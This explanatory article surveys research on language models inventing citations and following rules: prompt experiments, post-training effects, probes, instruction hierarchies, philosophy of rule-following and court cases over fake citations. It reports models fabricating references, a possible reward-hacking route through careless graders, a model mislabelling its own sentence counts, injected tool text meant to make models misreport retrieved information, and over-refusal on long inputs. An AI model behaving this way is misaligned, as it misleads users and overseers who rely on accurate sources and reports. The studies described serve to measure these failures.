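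Longer answers have more room for citations, so Naboulsi included the prompt that asked only for length. About 45% of the answers to it contained an invented citation. Asking for citations raised the rate by a further 28 percentage points (13 without the correction), so length alone doesn't explain the effect.

The rate for base checkpoints instead fell from 9.0% to 0.8%, mostly because they stopped citing sources, not because they were more careful. The pattern also failed to hold when Naboulsi added three more checkpoints. One of them, the base version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, invented citations in 47.8% of answers to the bare question and in 71.7% when asked for sources, much like a post-trained model. Naboulsi could not explain this. With all fifteen checkpoints included, the rate for the post-trained ones still rose from 35.2% to 74.9%.

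Part of that rise comes from the models citing more sources. An answer counts as fabricated if any of its citations is invented, so an answer with more citations is more likely to count even if each citation is no less accurate.

Naboulsi therefore repeated the analysis, adjusting for the number of citations. Before the adjustment, asking for sources multiplied the odds of an invented citation by a factor 6.75 times as large in post-trained checkpoints as in base ones. After it, the factor was 2.28 times as large. The adjustment doesn't cleanly separate the two effects, because the prompt itself changes how many citations a model gives. But the drop suggests that a good part of the problem is that post-trained models comply with the request by writing more references.

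### Permission to abstain

Permission to abstain had a large effect in the opposite direction. The figures below cover all twelve checkpoints, including the base ones. The last column averages the rates that Naboulsi gives for the three kinds of question.

| Prompt | Answers with any citation | Citations per answer | Answers with an invented citation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 67.7% | 0.87 | 34% |
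| At least two citations | 66.6% | 1.48 | 52% |
| Permission to abstain | 31.9% | 0.46 | 11% |
| Long answer | 70.2% | 0.97 | 37% |

Compared with the bare question, the permission roughly halved the share of answers that cited anything. It cut the share with an invented citation by about two thirds, more than the drop in citing alone would explain. Among answers that cited something, about half contained an invented citation after the bare question, compared with about 35% after the permission. Shorter lists can't account for this improvement, because these answers averaged about 1.4 citations after the permission and 1.3 after the bare question.

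The permission also reduced the share of good answers, meaning those that cited something and contained no invented citation, from about 34% to about 21%. It eliminated two thirds of the bad answers and about two fifths of the good ones. These figures are approximate calculations from Naboulsi's totals, which leave out a small number of answers whose citations nobody could verify.

The breakdown by type of question shows where the improvement came from:

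| Type of question | Question alone | At least two citations | Permission to abstain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-known works exist | 16.2% | 44.9% | 11.4% |
| Only an obscure work exists | 29.4% | 50.9% | 8.2% |
| No such work exists | 55.0% | 60.8% | 13.9% |

The rate in the first column fell by less than a third for well-known works and by more than 70% for the other two types. If the models had left out half their citations at random, each rate would have fallen by roughly half. Naboulsi's statistical model gives a similar result for the post-trained checkpoints alone, with the odds of an invented citation falling by roughly 30% for questions about well-known works and by about 90% for the others. Goldberg's account predicts this pattern, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that a text predictor cannot apply such an instruction at all.

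But the instruction was not a reliable rule. Even with it, about one in seven answers to the unanswerable questions cited an invented source, as did one in nine answers to questions where well-known works were available.

These results are also less certain than those for the request for citations. The effect of the permission varied more between checkpoints than that of any other prompt. The model that checked the citations changed partway through the work and began to classify more of them as invented, even though the mix of citations stayed the same. Naboulsi tested whether the amount of searching behind each verdict affected some prompts more than others, and found the difference mainly in the answers to this prompt.

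The paper gives an abstention rate of 41.2% in one place but calls the rate "near zero" in two others. The 41.2% matches the share of analysed answers, across all four prompts, that contained no citation, so it includes answers to bare questions that did not ask for sources.

The paper doesn't define the near-zero rate. It probably refers to answers that openly decline, because Naboulsi compares it with a study of science problems in which abstentions rose from 0% to 27.3% when the prompt allowed them. If so, the models responded to the permission mostly by leaving out citations, without adding "I cannot verify a source for this". A reader would see fewer false references but would not learn which claims had no source.

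### What post-training contributed

The same study found that, on questions about obscure works, the estimated share of answers with an invented citation rose from 4.8% in the base models to 56.7% in the final releases. Most of the rise came early, with the odds of an invented citation reaching 10 times those of the base models after training on example answers and 17 times after further training on preferences. The odds did not rise again in the final releases.

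However, the base models' rates are low partly because they cite so little. The OLMo 2 base model cited something in 5.3% of its answers, compared with 76.3% for the final release. Post-training taught these models to cite, and the number of invented citations grew with the total.

Naboulsi had predicted that the rise would be steepest for obscure works, because a model would be most likely to invent a reference where a real one plausibly existed but was hard to recall. A model that only lacked knowledge should do equally badly on obscure and unanswerable questions, while one that training had pushed towards well-sourced answers might treat them differently.

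Contrary to the prediction, the rise for obscure works was not significantly steeper than for well-known ones across twelve checkpoints. Naboulsi then noticed that the study had included only 12 of the 23 checkpoints in the registered plan, which gave it a 73% chance of detecting an effect of the expected size. Adding three more checkpoints raised that to 83%, but the result was again null, and the estimated difference was now slightly in the opposite direction.

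In another experiment, Naboulsi tested whether a grader who never checks sources would favour the models that invent more. Naboulsi trained a simple program to prefer answers based on the number of citations, their formatting, and how plausible the author names and journals looked. After training on Tülu 3 answers, the program preferred answers from the final release of OLMo 2 to those from its base model 86% of the time. When both answers had the same number of citations, this fell to 52%, close to chance, so the preference depended mostly on the number of citations.

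This shows that an ordinary, careless grader could reward models for inventing sources, but not that the graders who trained these models did so. Post-trained models may also invent citations because they follow instructions. If a user demands two citations and the model has none, the easiest way to satisfy the request is to invent two. Naboulsi acknowledges that the data cannot distinguish this explanation from reward hacking, and that doing so would take an experiment that changes the reward during training.

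A demand for citations conflicts with a rule against inventing them whenever the model has nothing real to cite. The four prompts included a request for citations and a warning against inventing them, but never together, though a student or researcher usually wants both.

### Whether the model has a signal to act on

Goldberg's argument depends on the model computing something different when it improvises a reference. Naboulsi looked for such a difference in the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3, the smallest of the final releases, using a compressed copy for lack of computing power.

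One probe learned to tell true statements from false ones. On new statements of the same kind, the probability that it ranked a random true statement above a random false one was 0.947, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On the model's own citations it scored 0.434, which was within the range of probes trained on shuffled labels, so the signal it used to separate true statements from false ones did not separate real citations from invented ones.

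Another probe, trained directly on citations, did much better, scoring 0.886 on citations from questions that were not in its training data. To check whether it was only detecting hard questions, Naboulsi trained a third probe to predict how readily the base model cited anything in response to each question. That probe scored 0.522 at identifying invented citations, so difficulty, at least as measured this way, doesn't explain the result.

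The findings support Goldberg's first condition, since there was a usable difference specific to citations. They also weaken some of his evidence for it. He relied on probes for false statements and unanswerable questions, but a general truth probe was useless for citations in this model.

However, the probe averaged activations over the tokens of a citation the model had already written. If the difference appears only while the model is writing the reference, it may come too late to stop the model from starting one. Naboulsi also read the activations without changing them, so it is unknown whether the models used this difference when the prompt allowed them to abstain.

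All four experiments used openly available models with 8 billion to 72 billion parameters. Naboulsi had planned to include commercial models but did not run them, so the results are not direct evidence about ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini.

### Other ways of wording the request

Several smaller studies have varied the prompt wording on commercial models. In *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?*, Zhao, Tang and Qian asked two commercial and two open models, without web access, for references on 144 questions. They compared a plain request for five references with four versions that demanded more, and searched two databases for each of the 17,443 resulting citations.

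Restricting the year of publication made the references worse than any other single demand did. The share that matched a real work fell from 38.1% to 11.9% for Claude Sonnet and from 23.5% to 1.9% for GPT-4o. The models could meet the restriction by writing a different number, and at most 2.6% of any model's references fell outside the required years. All the date ranges ended in 2025, which probably made the task harder, as requests for recent work did in Naser's audit.

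In this study, an honesty instruction telling models not to claim access to memorised training documents had little effect on the share of real references. The share fell slightly for GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3.1, while the changes for Claude Sonnet and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 were within the margin of error. The models also left out more of the identifiers readers use to look up papers, which made invented references harder to recognise. But the instruction concerned what models say about themselves, so it is a poor proxy for a rule against inventing sources.

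More demanding requests did not always lower the share of real references. When the prompt asked for eight references organised like a survey of the field, Claude Sonnet's share rose to 47.5%, while Qwen 2.5's fell from 9.0% to 2.0%. Claude Sonnet may have recalled more real papers because the topic was broad. The effect of the same wording may therefore depend on how much a model knows.

Davis and Mahmoud (2026), in *Citation Constraints and Reference Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, had Gemini 3, ChatGPT 5.1, ChatGPT 4o and Microsoft 365 Copilot write a total of 36 academic-style documents. Documents written under stricter citation requirements tended to have more invalid or inconsistent references, while those written without such requirements more often made claims with no support. The sample is too small to be conclusive, but the results suggest that when a model cites less,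 it may leave out a false reference and still make the unsupported claim.

Adıgüzel and Çeler (2026), in *Accuracy and Error Patterns of References Generated by Large Language Models*, come closest to directly testing "do not fabricate" on a model from 2026. They used three prompts to ask GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for references on ten topics in endodontics, the branch of dentistry that deals with root canals. One prompt was a simple request, another asked for works indexed in PubMed, and the strictest told the model to act as an expert academic librarian and give only real, verifiable references with correct identifiers and no fabricated citations.

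Each reference scored 0 if it was fabricated, 1 if it was real but contained an error, and 2 if it was fully correct. GPT-5's average score rose from 1.22 with the simple prompt to 1.28 with the strictest, and Claude's rose from 1.70 to 1.88. The differences between the prompts were not statistically significant (P = 0.249, meaning that differences at least this large would arise about a quarter of the time if the prompts had no effect).

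The study could hardly have found an effect on fabrication, though, because each model invented only one reference out of 150. The topics were common clinical ones, and the models could cite any paper, whereas the models in the study by Topaz and colleagues had to fill a particular gap. The models may also have searched the web, since Adıgüzel and Çeler used the public chat interfaces and don't report whether search was on.

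Most of the faults were wrong details, and 74% of GPT-5's references cited a real paper but contained at least one error. The strictest prompt produced the fewest mistakes in titles and journal names, but the models got identifiers wrong about as often with every prompt. The strictest prompt also combined the rule with the librarian role and a request for correct identifiers, so even a clear improvement would not have shown which of the three caused it.

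No known published study of 2026 models compares how the same model answers the same request for references with and without "do not invent sources". Naser's prompts told every model to cite only papers it was confident existed, but the audit had no matching request without that instruction. To show how the instruction affects both real and invented references, such a test would have to report how many of each the two versions of the prompt produced.

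Researchers are already getting advice that goes beyond the evidence. Times Higher Education's *Safeguards against GenAI hallucination in literature reviews* (2026), by three accounting academics at Xi'an Jiaotong-Liverpool University, offers a sample prompt with strict rules, including "silence is preferable to fabrication", but reports no test of it. Two parts of the prompt fit the available results. It lets the model return fewer papers than the user asked for, which removes the pressure to fill a list, and it gives the model a sentence to write when it cannot verify a reference.

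Another of its rules tells the model to quote one exact sentence from each article, with the page or section, and to leave the article out if it cannot. This may backfire, because a model without access to the article has to reconstruct the sentence from its training, as it does the reference, and may invent the quotation too. The academics also tell researchers to look up the identifier of every reference the model suggests, however strict the prompt.

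## How compliance falls with more rules, rewording and conflict

The sample prompt from Times Higher Education contains several rules, and a company's system prompt may contain dozens, on tone, length, format and topics to avoid. Checking a citation rule means looking up every reference, so researchers who study lists of rules mostly use ones that a program can check from the text alone, such as "write exactly three paragraphs" or "do not use the word 'however'".

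### Many rules at once

Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, asked five models to write short essays while following 10 to 160 rules at once. Five rules appeared in every prompt: a word-count range, a required first word, closing sentence and number of paragraphs, and a ban on exclamation marks. The others required or forbade particular words. Eliav wrote the rules in four formats and put them in either the system prompt or the user's message. Across these variations, each model gave 160 answers for each number of rules. The table shows the share of answers that satisfied every rule.

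| Model | 10 rules | 20 rules | 40 rules | 80 rules | 120 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.8% | 75.0% | 23.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 91.9% | 82.5% | 31.2% | 1.9% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85.0% | 59.4% | 11.9% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen 35B | 72.5% | 45.0% | 10.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen 27B | 58.8% | 35.0% | 9.4% | 0.6% | 0% |

The paper's abstract gives a perfect-answer rate of zero for every model at 80 or more rules, but the figures here amount to four perfect answers out of 800 at 80 rules and none at 120 or more.

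Much of this fall occurs because small failure rates compound. If a model follows each rule 98% of the time and the errors are independent, the probability that it follows all of 80 rules is 0.98^80, or about 20%. With 160 rules, the probability is about 4%.

The models did worse than compounding alone would predict. Claude Sonnet 5's 93.8% at 10 rules corresponds to about 99.4% per rule, again assuming independent errors. At that rate, about 60% of its answers would still have been perfect at 80 rules. Its results at 20 and 40 rules correspond to 98.6% and 96.5% per rule, so it became less likely to follow each rule as the list grew. The real decline was probably steeper, because every prompt included the same five harder rules and the longer lists added easier ones. The word limit may also have contributed, since it stayed the same while the number of words the essay had to include went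 up.

An earlier test seems to show much better compliance. In *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?*, Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues (2025) told 20 models to write a business report that included every word on a list of 10 to 500 words. The two strongest models missed almost none of the words until the list reached 150 or more, and the best score on the 500-word list was 68%.

Newer models have beaten those scores. Arize, which sells monitoring tools for AI systems, repeated the test in May 2026 and described it in *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions*. Three of the older models performed much as they had in 2025, while current ones included all 500 words. When Arize lengthened the list, GPT-5.5 included about 99% of the words at up to 5,000, apart from one dip. Claude Opus 4.7 included about half at 5,000, and DeepSeek V4 Pro omitted nearly half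 at 2,000. This was a vendor's informal test, and Arize has not published its full method.

These results are compatible with Eliav's because the two tests count different things. Arize reports the share of rules a model followed, so an answer can score 99% while leaving out about 50 of 5,000 required words. Eliav counts only answers with no violations, which is the standard that matters for a rule meant to hold every time. The tests also use different kinds of rules. A model satisfies "include the word 'revenue'" as soon as it writes the word, but whether it meets a paragraph count or word limit depends on the whole text.

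Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, gave 15 models between 1 and 12 rules drawn from 36 types, using a program to reject combinations that no text could satisfy. Some rules were ordinary, such as a set number of paragraphs, and others were odd, such as making every sentence longer than the one before. GPT-5.5, the best model, satisfied every rule in at least half of its answers when given up to six rules, but not when given seven. Claude Opus 4.7 fell below half at six rules, and 12 of the 15 models did so at three or fewer. The kind of rule matters a lot, since GPT-5.5 can work thousands of required words into a report but often fails with seven rules when some of them involve counting or keeping track. Telling models to plan their answer before writing made no difference.

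Vasileva also tested whether failures are independent. For each pair of rules, she measured how strongly a failure on one went with a failure on the other, on a scale where 0 means no connection and 1 means they always fail together. The average was 0.067. The main exceptions were pairs of rules that depend on the same feature of the text. For example, a model that writes the wrong number of sentences breaks every rule that involves the number of sentences.

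This supports the arithmetic above, but only for a particular model and particular rules. Given eight rules, the models followed each one 41% of the time on average and all eight 5.7% of the time. Multiplying 41% by itself eight times gives less than 0.1%. The measured rate is much higher mainly because the 41% averages strong models with weak ones and easy rules with hard ones, and the strong models produced most of the answers that followed all eight. Applying the formula to an average can therefore greatly underestimate how often models follow every rule.

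Real prompts also contain rules that clash. *Instruction Stacking Collapse* (Anand and Chattaraj, 2026) combined up to 20 rules, drawn at random from a pool of 22, without removing contradictions. As the number of rules rose from one to 20, the share followed fell from about 96% to 60% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 43% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 20% for GPT-5-mini. Much of this loss was unavoidable, because nearly every prompt with 20 of the 22 rules must have included contradictory ones, such as "at most 50 words" and "at least 150 words". A rule to answer in JSON, a strict data format, was incompatible with nine others. In one case GPT-5-mini produced valid JSON and thereby broke four of its other seven rules, without noting this in its answer.

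Anand and Chattaraj also found that models broke some pairs of compatible rules more often than the rules' separate failure rates would predict. They put the share of such pairs at about 12%, although their own 95% interval runs from 4.6% to 11.6%. Vasileva found almost no such interference. The two studies used different rules and models, so it is unclear how widely either result applies.

Rewriting the list of rules helped the weaker models. Anand and Chattaraj had Claude Sonnet 4.6 group the rules, merge overlapping ones and state which takes priority when rules conflict. For lists of 8 to 20 rules, GPT-5-mini's compliance rate rose by 11 percentage points and Gemini's by about 3, but the rewrite made no reliable difference to Claude Sonnet 4.6's.

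A rule's position has a limited effect on whether models follow it. Jaroslawicz and colleagues found that models broke rules near the end of a list more often than those near the start, mainly when the list had 150 to 200 rules. The difference shrank in longer lists, where models broke rules throughout. Vasileva shuffled much shorter lists and found almost no effect. Eliav found that moving all 160 rules from the system prompt to the user's message helped two models, hurt two and made no clear difference to Claude Sonnet 5.

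### The same request in other words

A model can also follow a rule in one wording and break it in another. In *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) started with the 541 prompts of IFEval, a standard test whose rules a program can check, and wrote nine variants of each, called cousin prompts. One original prompt asks for a blog post of at least 400 words about sleeping well. Some of its cousins reword the request. Others add a harmless extra request, such as plain-text formatting, or change a detail, such as asking for around 450 words instead.

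Dong and colleagues' measure, reliable@10, counts a group of ten prompts as passed only if the model satisfies the original and all nine cousin prompts. They had the models always choose the most likely token, so differences within a group come from the prompts, not random sampling.

GPT-5 had the smallest relative drop of the 46 models, 18.3%, passing 95.9% of the original prompts but only 78.4% of the groups. Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, had the largest, 61.8%, falling from 58.0% to 22.2%. A high score on the original prompts did not guarantee a small drop. Google's Gemma-3-27B ranked 17th among the open models on the original prompts but 7th on the groups.

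If GPT-5 had failed independently on 4.1% of all prompts, it would have passed only about 66% of the groups. Its failures were instead concentrated in certain groups, so some requests are hard for it in almost any wording, but it handles most requests reliably.

Plain rewording lowered compliance the least. GPT-5 passed the original and all three reworded versions in 90.4% of groups, compared with 88.7% when the variants changed a detail and 86.5% when they added a request. The lower score for added requests fits the results on longer lists, since the answer has one more thing to satisfy. In a preliminary experiment with the small model Qwen3-8B, changing "at most 600" words to "at most 610" could be enough to make many answers fail.

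The paper dates from December 2025, so its scores don't cover models from 2026. Newer models generally did better within the study. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, passed 27.9% of the groups, about a third of GPT-5's score. Even so, a user who finds that "do not invent sources" works in one prompt has tested only one prompt from such a group.

### Which instruction wins

Instructions can also conflict because they come from different people. A university's system prompt might tell an assistant to cite only works it can verify, and a student might then ask for ten references anyway. Developers deal with this through an instruction hierarchy, of the kind Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI described in 2024. OpenAI trained gpt-oss, for example, to put system instructions first, then the developer's, then the user's. Text that a tool returns, such as a web page or an email, comes last and should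 be treated only as information.

Models differ widely in how well they have learned to put the system prompt ahead of user messages. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) tested eight models with system prompts and user messages that conflicted on format, vocabulary and style. Some models mostly followed the system prompt, some mostly followed the user, and others gave both equal weight. Among Google's Gemma 4 models, the larger ones gave more weight to the system prompt.

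*IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) reports a much larger test, with 2,323 conflicts between instructions and 32 model configurations. In some conflicts, the user asked for something the system prompt ruled out. In others, the user set a task and a tool returned text containing an instruction the user had not given. A model passed if it followed the higher-priority instruction.

| Model | System prompt against user | User against tool text |
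|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 97.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.1% | 100.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | 92.7% | 61.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 71.1% | 33.7% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 60.4% | 5.4% |
| Average of 32 configurations | 84.6% | 69.6% |

Similar tasks without a conflict had average pass rates of 96.6% and 98.3%, so the conflict caused most of the failures. The best models now handle both kinds well, but Grok 4.20 shows that a good result on one doesn't guarantee a good result on the other. Claude Opus 4.6's perfect score covers only the scenarios in this test.

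Compliance also depended on the type of rule here. When users pushed against the system prompt, the models followed limits on topic and opinion 93.8% of the time, but a ban on using any tools only 53.2% of the time. When a tool's text contained an instruction to misreport the information a model had just retrieved, the models resisted in 45.4% of cases. An assistant that looks up papers before citing them would need to resist such instructions, because its sources reach it as tool text.

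On a matched set of conflicts between system prompt and user, average compliance rose from 78.3% with a plain statement of the rule to 93.2% when the system prompt also told the model to ignore attempts to override it. A third version, which also prescribed how to refuse, scored 85.0%. To pass that version, models had to both obey the rule and refuse in the prescribed way, so the lower score doesn't show that they broke the original rule more often.

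Some of the difficulty may come from the graders that developers use in training. *IF-RewardBench* (2026) tested language models as judges of other models' answers. When the system prompt and the user conflicted, most judges picked the better of two answers less often than random guessing would, because they tended to prefer the answer that pleased the user and broke the system prompt. A developer who trained an assistant with such a judge would reward it for putting the user's request above the system prompt.

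### Rules that forbid something

Prohibitions such as "do not invent sources" may work badly because the model computes its probabilities from text that includes the prompt, so naming a thing there can make it more likely to appear in the answer. One commenter on Goldberg's note had this worry about the word "hallucinate". Jaroslawicz and colleagues cite DIM-Bench, a 2025 test in which models were vulnerable to negative or distracting requirements.

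Models do, however, follow bans on single words well. In Vasileva's test, models obeyed a rule to avoid a certain word 98% of the time when it was the only rule, the same rate as for a rule to include certain words. Averaged over all list lengths, they obeyed the ban 90% of the time and the requirement 80%. When she paired a ban on digits with an incompatible rule about the sum of the numbers in the text, the models kept the ban in 91% of cases and never satisfied the other rule. An older paper, *When Instructions Multiply* (2025), reports that GPT-4o, a model from 2024, did slightly worse with forbidden keywords (95%) than with required ones (98%).

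Forbidding a word is probably easier to obey than requiring one because most short essays wouldn't contain the forbidden word anyway, whereas a required word has to be worked in. A ban becomes difficult when the forbidden thing is what the model would otherwise write. Vasileva's models avoided a given letter of the alphabet only 47% of the time, even with no other rules, since almost every sentence offers a chance to slip. When they failed, about 70% of the violations came in the first fifth of the answer. The ban on all tools in *IH-Benchmark* probably failed so often because the user was asking for something that called for a tool. Models followed a ban on one particular tool 89.5% of the time.

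The same distinction applies to citations. Naser's models never broke the ban on citing, but that rule resembles a ban on using a particular word. "Do not invent sources" matters most when the user has asked for sources, so the rest of the prompt encourages the model to give a reference.

None of these experiments tests the same requirement in both positive and negative wording, so they can't show whether "cite only works you can identify" would do better than "do not invent sources". They do suggest that the negative wording matters less than how likely the model already was to produce the forbidden output.

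### Long inputs

The rest of the input can weaken a rule's effect, and inputs can now run to hundreds of thousands of tokens. In a 2025 study that Eliav cites, Hong and colleagues tested 18 models and found none that could reliably retrieve information across its whole context window.

Eliav's own experiment used newer models and a fictional universe of 8,780 star systems, guilds and creatures. A program generated all the facts, so no model could have learned them in training. Eliav gave the models between 2,000 and 512,000 tokens of this material and asked for particular details. Up to 64,000 tokens, all five models answered at least 98% of the questions correctly. At 512,000, Claude Sonnet 5 got between 67% and 87% right, depending on how Eliav had formatted the material, and Gemini 3.5 Flash got between 93% and 100%. At 128,000 tokens, Claude Haiku 4.5 got 38% right when the facts were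 in plain text and over 80% in each of the other three formats.

Eliav also asked about details that the material never gave, such as an attribute missing from the description of a guild. In 5,760 responses, no model made up an answer, whereas more than half of the biomedical references in the study by Topaz and colleagues were fabricated. The tasks are very different, though. Eliav's models had the material in front of them, and because it described invented places, the missing details did not exist anywhere else. The biomedical models had to fill a gap from memory.

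The perfect record may also be partly due to models declining to answer. Eliav gave the models a false statement and asked whether it was right. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered every question at 2,000 tokens but declined 89.6% of them at 128,000, and Claude Sonnet 5's refusals rose from 15.4% at 2,000 to 78.8% at 512,000. A model that declines to answer doesn't invent anything, but it also withholds answers that are in the text.

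This experiment measured memory for facts, not whether a model still obeys a rule from the start of a long input. None of the other tests here measures compliance with a rule over a long conversation. The recall results give some reason to expect compliance to decline, but do not show by how much.

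## How a person follows a rule and how a model does

A manager who tells a new librarian "do not invent sources" will probably expect to say it only once. For that to work, the librarian has to understand the rule, remember it, notice when she is about to break it, look the source up if she is unsure, and care about the consequences of getting it wrong. A language model has counterparts to some of these, and tools or step-by-step reasoning can supply part of the rest.

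### The librarian's steps and the model's

Judging by their answers, understanding is the step that models manage best. In Naboulsi's experiments, permission to abstain reduced invented citations most where well-known works were lacking, which is the kind of effect it should have. A librarian would also apply the rule to cases her manager never mentioned. She would not, for example, pass off a half-remembered article as "a recent Danish study", because that is also inventing a source. The citation studies mostly count formal references, so they don't show whether models extend the rule in the same way.

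A model has the exact wording of a rule in its prompt, but for that conversation at most. A librarian taught the same rule may forget the wording within a month and still follow it out of habit.

It is harder to compare how the two notice that they are about to break a rule. A librarian usually has some sense of whether she remembers an article or is piecing one together, though that sense can mislead her. Naboulsi's probe detected a difference of this kind in one model's activations, but only from citations the model had already written. Reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, have a chance to act earlier, because they can list candidate references in that working, question each one and leave some out. How much this helps depends on how well they recognise their own inventions.

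Reasoning cannot replace looking a source up, because a model's reasoning comes from the same weights as its answer. A model with a search tool can look the source up, but it has to use the tool and copy the result correctly. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* cites a 2025 article by Varun Magesh and colleagues, who found that even legal research tools that retrieve documents for the model hallucinate at rates of 17% to 33%.

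Models have no clear counterpart to fear of the consequences. A librarian who invents sources can lose her job, and she can think about that before she writes. For a model, a threat in the prompt is only more text, which helps if training has linked such text to careful answers. Developers penalise bad outputs during training, but the penalty works by making similar outputs less likely afterwards. Once the model is in use, the person who relied on an invented source bears the consequences.

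### A decision and a trained process

The main difference is that a person decides in each case whether to apply a rule, while training changes the process that produces a model's output. The librarian can apply her manager's rule an hour later to a kind of document she has never seen, and she can also decide to break it. The model's behaviour depends on the training examples and the grader, regardless of the rule the developer had in mind.

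A written instruction falls somewhere between the two. The user words it as a manager would, but it works mainly because of post-training.

However, people also learn rules through correction. Children speak grammatically long before anyone tells them a rule of grammar, and an experienced librarian writes out a full reference without thinking about the rule. Teachers and employers praise, scold and mark work so that the right behaviour becomes automatic, which is somewhat like post-training.

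A reasoning model can also work explicitly with a stated rule by quoting it in its working, comparing a draft with it and revising the draft. Developers train some models to reason over written rules in this way. But quoting a rule does not guarantee that the answer complies. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a request for a letter whose sentences had to alternate between 12 and 18 words. The model's working contained the requirement, a remark that exact counting is hard and a decision to approximate. The model still labelled the letter's sentences "(12)" and "(18)", although the first one, labelled "(12)", has 11 words.

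A person in a hurry might do the same, so such failures don't distinguish models from people. A clearer difference is how widely one correction applies. A librarian whose manager catches her inventing a source can stop doing it in all her work. Correcting a model in a chat affects only that chat, unless the software saves a note and adds it to later prompts. To change the model's behaviour everywhere, a developer has to train it further and then measure whether the training worked.

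### Acting in accordance with a rule and following it

Philosophers distinguish following a rule from merely acting in accordance with it. Someone who has never heard of chess might slide a bishop diagonally across a board. The move accords with the rules of chess, but the person isn't following them.

In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein examined what it means to follow a rule. In one example (§185), a teacher trains a pupil to write out number series and tests him on numbers up to 1,000. When the teacher has him continue the "add 2" series beyond 1,000, he writes 1,000, 1,004, 1,008, 1,012. The teacher objects, and the pupil replies that he went on in the same way. His earlier answers fit "add 2", but they also fit "add 2 up to 1,000 and 4 after that".

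Saul Kripke developed the problem in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). Suppose a man has only added numbers smaller than 57, and he works out that 68 + 57 is 125. A sceptic asks how he knows that by "plus" he always meant addition. Perhaps he meant "quus", an operation that gives the same result as addition when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. In that case he should answer 5. His past answers fit both operations, and the meaning of any instructions he once gave himself can be doubted in the same way.

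One reply is that he meant addition because he is disposed to answer 125. Kripke rejected this because people are also disposed to make mistakes. A rule settles what someone ought to answer, which can differ from what he is disposed to answer.

The same doubt applies to a model's references. If every reference in a test is correct, the result fits the rule "cite only works that exist", but it also fits "write the most probable reference", since for famous works the most probable reference is usually the real one. The two rules give different results only for obscure works, just as the pupil's rule differs from "add 2" only after 1,000. Only a test that includes obscure works can distinguish them, and any finite test still leaves other possible rules.

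Kripke also considered whether a machine could embody a rule. He pointed out that real machines break down, and that which of their outputs count as malfunctions depends on what the designer intended. Similarly, when a language model invents a reference, the computation may have run exactly as its weights determine. The result is an error because people wanted references to real works.

Wittgenstein argued that grasping a rule can't always mean interpreting it, because every interpretation would itself need interpreting (§201). He held that following a rule is a practice, and that someone who thinks he is following a rule may be wrong (§202). Kripke took this to mean that no fact about a person considered alone makes it true that he follows a rule, and that other people are justified in saying he does when his answers agree with theirs. Few commentators think Wittgenstein held that view.

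By Wittgenstein's argument, neither a high compliance rate nor a correct recital of a rule proves that a model follows it. We also can't show that people follow rules and models don't by pointing to an inner act of understanding that models lack, because on his account no such act determines whether a person is following a rule either.

The argument leaves open whether a model can take part in a practice such as citing. It learned from texts whose writers mostly followed the practice, users correct it, and developers use models to judge other models' answers. But unlike a librarian, a model doesn't answer to anyone when it breaks the rule.

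The argument also doesn't settle how reliable a model is. A pocket calculator arguably doesn't follow the rules of arithmetic, yet people can depend on its results. Likewise, a user who needs real references would be satisfied with a model that always acted in accordance with the rule. For that user, the distinction matters mainly in unfamiliar cases, where a model's good record on familiar ones may not carry over.

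### When people break the rule

People can have everything they need to follow the rule and still break it. In *Flycatcher Corp. Ltd v. Affable Avenue LLC* (2026), Judge Katherine Polk Failla of the federal court in Manhattan wrote that the lawyer for Affable, a defendant in a trademark case, filed false citations three times. By his own count, 14 of the 60 cases in his June 2025 brief did not exist. Another defendant's lawyer reported the errors, and the court ordered Affable's lawyer to explain why it should not sanction him. In his written explanation, he attributed a quotation to a real court decision when it came from an article about that decision.

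In July, Judge Failla reminded Affable's lawyer in an order that using AI did not excuse him from verifying his cases. Three weeks later he submitted a proposed reply brief that cited another nonexistent case. In February 2026 she entered default judgment against Affable because of his conduct.

The lawyer knew the rule, since the court had just restated it, and he had reason to fear the consequences. He could also have looked the cases up in Westlaw or Lexis, the main legal databases, at a bar association library. He told the court that he had not had time to go there before filing the first brief, so he had run it three times through AI programs, which could make the same kind of error. Failla disbelieved much of his account, but the lawyer admitted that he never fully checked the citations himself, which was the most important step.

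Charlotin's online database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, collects decisions in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on AI-hallucinated material, usually fake citations. Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, reports that the database listed 2,184 cases on 10 October 2026, of which 1,492 were from the United States. Of the US entries, 885 involved people representing themselves, some of whom may not have known that a chatbot can invent cases. Another 587 involved lawyers, whose professional duties include reading what they cite. The lawyers' entries rose from 4 in 2023 and 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in the first nine months or so of 2026.

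The number of cases may have peaked. According to Keckley (2026), in *Scholar Warns AI Pitfalls Can Go Beyond Hallucinations*, it fell worldwide in both the second and third quarters of 2026. But it remained high, as Legal Reader's *AI "Hallucinations" Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* gives 574 US cases for the first half of 2026, against 526 for all of 2025. These counts are not failure rates, because nobody knows how many filings contained AI-generated citations that were correct or went unchallenged. An entry may also record only a warning.

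Even courts have broken the rule against inventing sources. Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026) describes an October 2026 ruling in which a US appeals court took a case away from a Mississippi federal judge after a law clerk used an AI tool and the resulting order cited an appellate decision that did not exist.

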